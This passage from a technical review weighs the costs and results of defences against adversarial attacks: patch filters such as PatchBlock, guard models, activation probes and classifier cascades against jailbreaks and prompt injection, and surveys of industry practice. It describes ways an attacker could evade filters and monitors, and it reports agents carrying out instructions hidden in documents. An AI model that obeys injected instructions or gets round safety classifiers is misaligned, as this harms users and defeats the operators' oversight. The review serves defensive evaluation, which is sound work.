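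Huckelberry and colleagues warn that someone who has copied a network could print a reusable sticker that hides a car from a parking camera, but they tested only digital changes calculated separately for each picture.

*DivQAT* (2025) adapts quantisation-aware training to make a model harder to copy. In its tests, this reduced the risk of copying without lowering accuracy. Such training wouldn't stop an attacker who already has the 32-bit original.

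### Defences that fit on a microcontroller

Adversarial training suits these chips because it adds no computation on the device. Costa and Pinto trained their networks adversarially at 32 bits and then rounded them to fewer bits. They counted a defence as working if accuracy fell by less than 20 points under attack, and every defence that worked on the 32-bit network also worked on the rounded versions. Rounding the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 8 bits lowered its clean accuracy only from 82.17% to 81.76%.

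This may not hold at lower precision. Costa and Pinto cite Song and colleagues, who found that below 5 bits, adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable than their full-precision versions. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, compared adversarially trained networks under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. The full-precision network kept 74.53% accuracy, one trained with simulated rounding kept 68.6%, and one rounded after training kept 62.85%. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts, so the networks seem to have lost general accuracy rather than robustness in particular. The absolute figures are suspiciously high, probably because the attack was weak. The full-precision network lost fewer than 4 points under attack, while even the record CIFAR-10 models lose about 20.

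Costa and Pinto also tested feature squeezing, a filter that reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture. It raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under transferred AutoAttack examples from 9.8% to 70.6%. On the larger coffee-plant pictures, it raised accuracy only from 9.5% to 14.4%. Both tests reused examples made for undefended networks, so the 70.6% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. BPDA would probably defeat the filter, as it defeated similar ones in 2018.

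They judge that feature squeezing can run on a microcontroller with suitable arithmetic hardware, but they didn't time it. PixelDefend, which also did worse in most of their tests, is too big for a microcontroller because its generative model has more than 2 million parameters. They suggest combining adversarial training with feature squeezing, at a "probably insignificant" overhead, but the experiments with filters on adversarially trained networks give little reason to expect a benefit from combining the two.

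Pruning is another way to shrink a network, by removing connections that contribute little. Bernhard and colleagues cite a method that combines pruning with grouping similar weights and retraining, and reduces the memory needed for AlexNet, an early image classifier, by a factor of 35. This figure measures only compression, and because pruning changes the network, its robustness needs to be tested again.

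*Recti-Q* (2026) reports that quantising a network after training, which means rounding its numbers, can make it considerably worse on corrupted pictures, such as a degraded photograph of a stop sign, even when its accuracy on clean pictures stays high. These corruptions aren't attacks, but they show that accuracy on clean pictures is a poor check on the effects of rounding.

### Adversarial patches

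An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one part of a picture, such as a printed sticker. The attacker can change the pixels in that part by any amount, but no others. This suits a physical attack because one sticker can work in many photographs and the attacker doesn't have to alter the camera's data.

Rounding a network to fewer bits makes adversarial patches less successful but doesn't stop them. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on 32-bit networks and applied them to rounded ones. The success rate of one attack, LAVAN, on an ImageNet ResNet-34 fell from 99.31% at 32 bits to 66.32% at 5 bits and 56.31% at 2 bits. They report success rates above 70% at 2 bits, but this is true of only some of their results. Many of the CIFAR-10 rates are above 70%, though one is 48.90%, and none of the ImageNet rates are.

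Training on patches helps mostly against patches like those used in training. On a network trained with simulated rounding, this training cut the success rate of an 8-by-8-pixel patch from 81.56% to 40.56%, but a patch made on a network with an unfamiliar bit width succeeded 71.42% of the time. Guesmi and colleagues propose varying the bit width during training, and report success rates up to 25% lower than with earlier defences.

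### PatchBlock step by step

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, January 2026) describes a filter that looks for the adversarial patch and weakens it before the image reaches the network. The filter requires no retraining and runs entirely on the CPU.

PatchBlock first slides a window across the picture to cut it into overlapping regions, with 50 pixels as the recommended window size. It then calculates how much the pixel values in each region reveal about those in neighbouring regions. The measure is mutual information:

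I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This measure is zero when two sets of values are unrelated and grows as one predicts the other better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that it is unusually high in regions containing a patch. Comparing each region only with its neighbours, rather than with the whole picture, cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

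Next, an isolation forest looks for outliers, using many decision trees that keep splitting the regions into smaller groups. Unusual regions end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. Standard isolation forests choose the splits at random, but PatchBlock looks for splits that separate the values well, so it needs fewer.

Finally, PatchBlock simplifies the most unusual regions with singular value decomposition, which writes a block of pixels as a sum of patterns ordered by strength. It keeps only enough of the strongest patterns to retain 85–90% of the information, then puts the simplified region back into the picture.

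### Accuracy, time and energy

The table gives ImageNet results for the Google Adversarial Patch, a standard attack. The Tensorbook is a laptop with a powerful graphics processor. The times are for processing one picture, with PatchBlock running on the CPU and the network on the graphics processor.

| Device and network | Clean accuracy | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock | PatchBlock time | Network time |
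|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorbook, ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |
| Tensorbook, ViT-16 | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.90% | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |
| Jetson Orin, ResNet-50 | 79.60% | 3.0% | 67.95% | 0.20 s | 0.06 s |
| Jetson Orin, ViT-16 | 84.35% | 0.05% | 78.10% | 0.20 s | 0.09 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-50 | 78.55% | 3.05% | 66.0% | 0.32 s | 0.07 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ViT-16 | 83.95% | 0.05% | 78.10% | 0.32 s | 0.09 s |

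PatchBlock recovers about 78 points of accuracy from almost nothing, which is impressive, and the results barely depend on the device. Its effect on clean pictures is less clear, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss as minimal but give no accuracy figure for clean pictures that have passed through PatchBlock. Some loss is likely, since the algorithm simplifies a fixed share of regions in every picture, whether or not there is a patch.

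PatchBlock's developers say that it preserves the system's throughput because the two processors work in parallel. But a pipeline can't run faster than its slower stage, which here is PatchBlock. An Orin Nano running a ResNet-50 on one picture at a time would drop from about 14 pictures per second to about 3. The developers process pictures in batches of two to four to reduce idle time, which may recover some of the lost speed, but they don't report the combined system's speed.

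PatchBlock takes longer on larger pictures. For detecting people in 416-by-416-pixel pictures, it needs 0.33 seconds on the laptop, 0.78 on the Orin and 1.38 on the Orin Nano. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use and name autonomous driving as an application. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in 1.38 seconds. In this test, PatchBlock raised the detector's score from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset. Those percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so there may have been very few test cases.

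PatchBlock uses 15.83 joules per batch, less than two similar defences, ODDR (20.57) and JEDI (48.87). These figures come from the laptop's power sensors, so they don't show how quickly PatchBlock would drain the battery of a device with a Jetson board.

### An attacker who knows about PatchBlock

Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows both the network and the defence, and they accept that adaptive attacks "may reduce robustness margins". However, they report results for standard patches, which are designed to fool the network without regard to the PatchBlock filter. The recovered accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

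An informed attacker could penalise high mutual information while optimising the patch, so that the patch looks more like its surroundings. They could also build the patch from strong, simple patterns, which singular value decomposition keeps, or add decoys elsewhere in the picture, since PatchBlock treats only a limited share of regions. Any of these might fail, but the published tests don't rule them out.

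PatchBlock's accuracy is nearly the same on all three devices, so a developer could design and run the adaptive attack on a desktop graphics card and use a small board such as a Jetson only to measure time and energy. For a quantised network, the final check should attack the exact rounded version that the device will run, both directly and with adversarial examples made on its 32-bit original.

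## Tests of low-cost filters for language models

In the image experiments, something always limited the attacker, whether it was how far a colour value could move or how large a sticker could be. Text has no equivalent limit. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete rewrite can keep its meaning, so no norm can separate small changes from important ones, and anyone can send a chatbot any text at all. The harm is different too. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the model obeys an instruction that someone else has hidden in a web page, email or other document. (Altered product photographs did something similar to the shopping agent.)

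Tests of text filters measure the share of attacks that the filter misses and the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake (the false-alarm rate). Small filters can run in only a few milliseconds and do well on test data that resemble their training data. On unfamiliar data, one or both rates are often much higher. The most efficient systems run a check that takes almost no computation on every request and send only the doubtful requests to a larger model.

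### Scoring or altering the prompt

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a prompt is. A small language model reads it token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. The perplexity of n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

so if every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some automated attacks add strings that look like gibberish, which have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The check takes one forward pass of a small model. It does nothing against a jailbreak in fluent English, and it is prone to false alarms on program code, lists of part numbers and languages that the small model barely knows.

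Paraphrasing uses a second model to reword the prompt before the main model receives it. This can break attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters, but a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a harmful request written in plain words. Paraphrasing also changes code and quotations that users want left alone. It is slow because the second model has to write out the whole prompt again, which takes five seconds for 500 tokens at 100 tokens per second. Retokenising keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens than usual. The splitting takes almost no time, but the main model then has more tokens to process, in combinations that were rare in its training, and may answer less accurately.

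SmoothLLM applies the voting idea of randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the main model on every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, it refuses; otherwise it returns one of the answers that isn't a refusal. The Gaussian theorem doesn't carry over, so the protection depends on how often the random changes break the attack. If they break it in 80% of copies, the attack survives a vote of five copies 5.8% of the time and a vote of eleven 1.2% of the time. But if they break it in only 40% of copies, it survives 68% of the time with five copies and 75% with eleven, so extra copies weaken the defence. Running five copies also takes about five times the main model's usual computation, which is a lot for a defence that needs no training.

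A warning in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model, adds only a few dozen tokens per request. It might tell the model to refuse certain requests, or to treat the contents of documents as information rather than orders. But it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead, and in McDonald and colleagues' work, similar warnings protected vision-language models only unevenly.

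### The speed and accuracy of guard models

Guard models are separate classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both. Small ones have roughly 22 to 600 million parameters, while the language models they protect usually have billions. In *Send a SCOUT First* (May 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested several prompt-injection detectors on the same 450 requests. They trained two compact language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, as classifiers. AlignSentinel and InstructDetector use the internal values of a larger language model, and PIGuard is a ready-made guard designed to avoid false alarms. The judge, GPT-4o, is a large OpenAI model prompted to label each request as an attack or harmless.

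| Detector | Time per request | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | under 1 ms | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| DistilBERT | about 6 ms | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| DeBERTa | 20 ms | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | 22 ms | 25.5% | 44.1% |
| AlignSentinel | 58 ms | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| InstructDetector | 60 ms | 54.9% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 450 ms | 9.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 1.46 s | 11.8% | 2.1% |

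The small detectors do badly here, partly because the test is deliberately difficult. More than half of the 255 attacks are embedded in long, complicated material such as web pages and tool outputs, and more than half of the 195 harmless requests contain instructions that a crude filter could mistake for an attack. Still, a filter that flags a fifth or more of such harmless requests would be unusable for automatic blocking in an assistant that reads this kind of material.

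A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. With the same prompt, GPT-5.1 missed 16.9% of attacks, GPT-5.2 missed 5.1% but flagged 38.5% of harmless requests, and Gemini 3.1 missed 55.7% of attacks. A different prompt might change their ranking, so a company that uses a large model as a judge has to test the model and prompt together.

Zhang and colleagues gave a small agent with simulated tools the 59 attacks that DeBERTa had missed, and it carried out the hidden instruction in 56 of them. With no filter, it did so in 252 of 255 attacks. A stronger agent might resist more.

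The times depend heavily on the software around the model. PIGuard took more than 20 times as long as the plain DeBERTa classifier, although it is also built on DeBERTa. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the same guard took 14.3 ms in one serving set-up and 32.75 ms in another, and that a guard with 0.6 billion parameters was slower than one with 1 billion.

Guard models can run on modest hardware. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a guard that also marks the words behind its decision, which helps people review blocked prompts. On an H100, its versions with 22 to 304 million parameters took 8 to 15 ms and used 1 to 3 GB of memory. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports about 50 ms for a 47-million-parameter guard on a CPU alone. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tests a 33-million-parameter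 embedding model with a simple classifier on a T4, an older data-centre graphics card. The recommended versions averaged about 50 to 70 ms, but the slowest 1% of requests took around 300 to 460 ms. Even that delay is tolerable for a chatbot that needs seconds to write an answer, but accuracy is a harder problem than speed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on attacks from the public benchmark BIPIA and similar collections. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, as a filter on material resembling their own 450 requests. They then tested both on two other datasets, IPI and IHEval. IPI hides instructions in retrieved documents, and IHEval covers conflicts between instructions of different rank, such as a developer's and a user's.

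| Test data | DeBERTa: missed / false alarms | Qwen3-4B filter: missed | GPT-4o judge: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 11.0% / 2.6% | 53.2% | 4.4% / 16.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 450 requests | 23.1% / 32.8% | 2.4% | 11.8% / 2.1% |
| IPI | 11.2% / 26.4% | 74.8% | 14.4% / 5.0% |
| IHEval | 1.2% / 97.0% | 65.8% | 0.8% / 37.4% |

Each trained filter does best on the data most like its training set. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rises from 2.6% to 97.0%, at which point it flags nearly everything. The Qwen filter instead lets most attacks through, despite having over 20 times as many parameters. The judge's performance also varies, but never as badly as that of the trained filters.

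Islam and Surdeanu found a smaller drop when they trained LEG on one collection of harmful prompts and tested it on others. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The largest version, trained on AEGIS2.0, scored 87.5% on prompts from that collection and 79.0% and 70.0% on two others. In another experiment, they removed four topics from a different training set. The score for one of them, copyright violations, fell from 87.3% to 62.2%, but the scores for the other three barely changed.

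Training data also strongly affects false alarms, so a buyer can't infer a guard's false-alarm rate from its size or design. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The 86-million-parameter LEG flagged 40.0% of them after training on AEGIS2.0 and 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. The 304-million-parameter version flagged 22.0% and 1.6%, respectively.

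*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar result for harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. One guard, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none, but it might also miss most real injections, so this result is hard to interpret without its detection rate.

Developers' own tests can be too easy. GuardNet reached an F1 of 0.92 on 50 examples that its developers had generated with a language model. On 200 examples from a public benchmark, its AUROC was 0.747, meaning that it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that published false-alarm rates below 1% come from test data that match the training data.

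Reflex-Guard caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in its main test and every example of two further attack families, but at its normal threshold of 0.25 it missed all 60 examples of a third family. A much lower threshold caught them, and Ahmed and colleagues say it would cause no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. But the precision they report at 0.25 implies that the same classifier flagged more than 100 of 2,000 harmless prompts. The two results can't both be true of the same data, so the lower threshold needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

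All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, and attackers who know the filter evade small guard models far more often.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Even a filter that keeps its accuracy can be hard to use when attacks are rare. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested guards on 150 prompt injections and 150 harmless requests. A model with 421 million parameters caught 61% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless requests. Three larger models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, caught 96 to 99% of the attacks when their thresholds allowed 1% false alarms.

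Suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of which are attacks, and its filter catches 97% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day the filter catches 9.7 attacks and flags 1,000 harmless requests. The chance that a flagged request is an attack is

0.0001 × 0.97 / (0.0001 × 0.97 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

so about 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Raising detection to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

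Small benchmarks can't measure very low false-alarm rates. A guard that flags none of 150 harmless requests could still flag up to 2.4% of harmless requests in wider use. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. A company can collect these from its own traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, and a person needs to check only the flagged ones.

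How an operator handles alarms matters as much as how often they occur. Blocking 1,000 customers a day is probably unacceptable, but sending 1,000 requests to a GPT-4o judge takes only about 25 minutes of judge time. If the judge made errors at the same rate as in Zhang and colleagues' test, it would clear all but about 21 of the false alarms and confirm eight or nine of the attacks. The real result would probably be worse, because the judge may misclassify some of the same requests as the filter.

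### Probes on the main model's activations

A probe avoids running a second language model. As the main model processes each token, it computes long lists of internal values, called activations, and the probe turns these into a score. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a contains the activations, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and the function σ converts the result into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

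Probes can also be accurate. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on a 27-billion-parameter model beat both smaller guard models and general language models used as judges on one public test. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that probes also suit streaming, because they score each token as it arrives, while a language-model classifier needs a new call for each chunk of text.

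Inputs unlike the training data remain a problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts close to a million tokens long. The table compares a linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe they selected and with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

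| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
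| Missed, automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack in a very long prompt because averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much computation.

Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. That is true of their overall error score, which is 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. The score counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which is sensible given how rare attacks are. But it therefore gives little weight to the probe's biggest weakness. In the automated red-teaming test, where another model rewrites the attacks,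 the probe misses twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Cascades and Anthropic's classifiers

A cascade runs an inexpensive check on everything and a better one on the cases that the first check flags or finds doubtful. If the checks need c₁ and c₂ units of computation per request, and a share e goes on to the second, the average is

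c₁ + e · c₂

With a probe, c₁ is close to zero, so the total depends almost entirely on e. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the other inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap.

Zhang and colleagues built a more elaborate cascade, SCOUT, for prompt injection. A 4-billion-parameter model predicts which small detectors will be right about a given request, those detectors vote, and GPT-4o judges many of the unclear cases. SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for GPT-4o alone, and took 0.88 seconds instead of 1.46. But its false-alarm rate was 7.2%, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. Overall, SCOUT classified about four more of the 450 requests correctly, and Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold on those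 same requests. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, the extra false alarms would probably outweigh the benefit of catching more attacks. On BIPIA, SCOUT had lower rates of both errors than GPT-4o and took about a fifth of the time. SCOUT needs a graphics card, and a fixed cascade without the predictor did nearly as well on the 450 requests, with 9.0% of attacks missed and 6.7% false alarms in about a second.

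Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of a cascade in commercial use. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to block. They target jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first system, from 2025, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

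Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic later replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. This was more robust but needed 50% more computation. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which passes on about 5.5%, and combined the scores of the probe and the exchange classifier to reach a decision.

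The table compares these systems. It gives computation relative to the separate classifiers, not to the language model. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
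| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Part of the saving comes from newer software and models, which made the large classifier three times as efficient even without the cascade. If the separate classifiers added about 23% to the language model's computation, as the 2025 system did, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different models.

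The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on computation. If the final system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be the most robust, as Cunningham and colleagues conclude, but one vulnerability is too few to be sure. Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system in the final round, which is a far harder test than a fixed collection of prompts. The system's refusal rate of 0.050% is much lower than the 0.38% of 2025, but slightly higher than that of the cascade before it.

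### Adversarial training in embedding space

A developer can also make the language model itself more robust. Ordinary adversarial training is awkward with text because PGD needs small steps, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. Searching for harmful combinations of words takes many forward passes for every training example. But the model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, which an attack can change by small amounts. Training in embedding space uses PGD to find changes to these vectors that make a harmful answer more likely, then adjusts the model to refuse anyway. The training also includes harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

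As with images, this training adds no computation per request. For a model with 7 billion parameters, ten attack steps and an update take about 0.3 trillion operations per token, so a single run on 10 million tokens of text would take an estimated two hours or so on an H100, at the rate assumed earlier for FARE. Memory is likely to be a bigger obstacle, since the model, its gradients and the training software's data have to fit on the available graphics cards. The developer must also test the model again for jailbreaks and needless refusals. The altered vectors usually don't correspond to any real text, so resistance to them doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks in words.

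### What a provider covers

A company that uses a hosted model gets whatever safety training and classifiers the provider applies. It usually can't add a probe or retrain the model in embedding space, because both require access to the model's internals. A company that downloads a model can do both, but it doesn't get the provider's external classifiers.

Providers' filters target the harms that the providers prioritise. Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect assistance with weapons of mass destruction, and Google's probes are designed to detect assistance with cyberattacks. Neither would stop a shop's assistant from offering an unauthorised discount, or an email assistant from following instructions in a stranger's email to forward a private message. Providers also can't know which documents a company trusts.

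The company therefore has to decide which text comes from outsiders and screen it before the model acts on it. A small guard is fast enough, but it should first run on the company's own traffic without blocking anything, so that someone can count the false alarms. The company then needs to try attacks on the guard and model together, and repeat the tests when either changes. Since some injections will still get through, it also has to limit what the assistant may do without approval.

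## What organisations do, and what a small one can afford

Testing a filter by attacking it, checking its alarms and limiting what an assistant may do all take staff time, and surveyed organisations spend little of it on dealing with attacks against their models. In recorded cases, criminals have mostly used simpler methods than gradient-based attacks. For a business that is rarely targeted, an adversarially trained model can therefore do more harm through added errors on ordinary inputs than it prevents. But adversarially training a small model costs little, so a business with a model worth attacking can usually afford it.

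### What surveys show about small firms

In the oldest of the surveys, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and found six that were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies. Of the 25 that answered a question about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, six chose theft of the model, and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

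Ten of the 28 organisations were small or medium-sized businesses, but none was a start-up, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where people think about security more than most. Ten organisations used machine learning as a hosted service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models. The interviews took place before most companies had a chatbot, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still reports the mismatch they found. Most research deals with evasion (altering a model's inputs, as adversarial examples do), while practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft.

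Two larger surveys include more people from small firms. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners, 22% of them at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but ordinary security problems such as access control were a larger concern. An organisation's size didn't predict whether it had experienced such attacks. The survey included only about 30 people from small organisations, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that a firm can be too small to attack.

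The second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), covered how much access outsiders have to AI systems. Of its 271 respondents, 34% worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Only 4.1% described a system in which an outsider could both see the model and choose its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described one in which an outsider could choose the inputs, whether or not they could see the model. About 24% allowed outsiders at least 1,000 queries, roughly what the Square attack uses on one picture, and most of these set no limit.

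The 4.1% probably understates the danger, because almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned someone else's model, and an attacker can use the original to design attacks if it is public.

Only 11% of respondents said that their application wasn't time-critical at all, and 35.8% needed results in real time, which rules out running the model on thousands of noisy copies of each input. More than half worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Many of these systems probably process business records rather than photographs, so the robust accuracies measured on pictures don't apply to them.

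Interviews help to explain why so few firms act. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes 15 interviews with practitioners. Thirteen mentioned some defence. All 13 named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption, and eight also named one specific to machine learning. In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that a main barrier was a lack of exposure to these attacks and to tools for studying them, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). That paper also reports its own small survey, in which five of 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Those with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Twelve people are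 too few to generalise from, and some were recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

The best evidence about the smallest businesses comes from outside machine learning. In interviews for *Mind the Gap* (2025), decision-makers at small and medium-sized businesses tended to assume that anything in the cloud was backed up and secure. Some left security entirely to outside professionals, and only the more technically minded budgeted for it each year. Businesses like these are unlikely to commission an adaptive attack to test an image filter.

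None of these surveys used a random sample. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, online communities and direct messages, which favours people who already care about the subject. The surveys also don't show how many small firms have lost money to an attack on a model, or how many use an adversarially trained one.

### Attacks on record

Public records contain very few crimes that involved adversarial examples. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks on machine learning, most of them from ATLAS, a public collection kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Three were academic demonstrations, such as a printed pattern on a hat that confuses face recognition. In three more, outsiders found and reported a weakness. One of these involved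 Cylance, an antivirus product whose list of trusted files contained text that could be added to malware to make it look harmless.

That leaves two cases in which somebody seems to have acted for gain. In one, fraudsters stole people's photographs, animated them with deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In the other, Google accused Microsoft's Bing in 2011 of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Neither required anyone to calculate a perturbation, and a network trained to resist changes of 8/255 would have accepted the deepfakes as readily as any other network would.

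Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. Leaving these out should have made automated attacks look more common than they are, yet the list still contains no malicious use of gradients. This absence fits a practitioner's account in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* that common criminals were exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without knowing that adversarial machine learning exists.

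However, we can't estimate how often these attacks happen from eight cases. A company that loses money this way has reasons to keep quiet, and it may mistake a successful adversarial example for an ordinary error. The list also predates most attacks on assistants that read email and web pages, which an attacker can carry out by writing a single sentence.

### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models now. An ordinary model fails when attacked, but a robust model makes more mistakes on clean inputs. They calculate that, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less clean accuracy than the share of inputs attacked multiplied by the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model would need at least 94.05% clean accuracy.

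Their calculation is generous to robust models in one respect, because it assumes that attacks don't make them any less accurate. A more realistic version uses measured robust accuracy. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, C the cost of a successful attack and c the cost of an ordinary error. A robust model pays when

q × (robust accuracy gained) × C > (1 − q) × (clean accuracy lost) × c

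The 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 53.44% robust accuracy and lose 7.59 points of clean accuracy. If an undefended model always fails under attack, the gain is the full 53.44 points, and the two sides are equal when attackers have altered about 12% of all inputs. If a successful attack is 100 times as expensive as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. The same calculation for other adversarially trained models gives:

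| Robust model | Robust accuracy gained | Clean accuracy lost | Break-even q, C = c | C = 10c | C = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 53.44 points | 7.59 points | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 32.12 points | 17.47 points | 35.2% | 5.2% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet, average | 46.69 points | 8.52 points | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-10, top of the leaderboard | 73.71 points | about 2.3 points | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

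For a service that classifies 10,000 pictures a day, 0.14% is 14 attacks a day. Few small firms are likely to face that many from people able to build adversarial examples, so the conclusion of Raff and colleagues holds for most of them. But it depends heavily on the cost ratio, and in a fraud check C may be thousands of times c.

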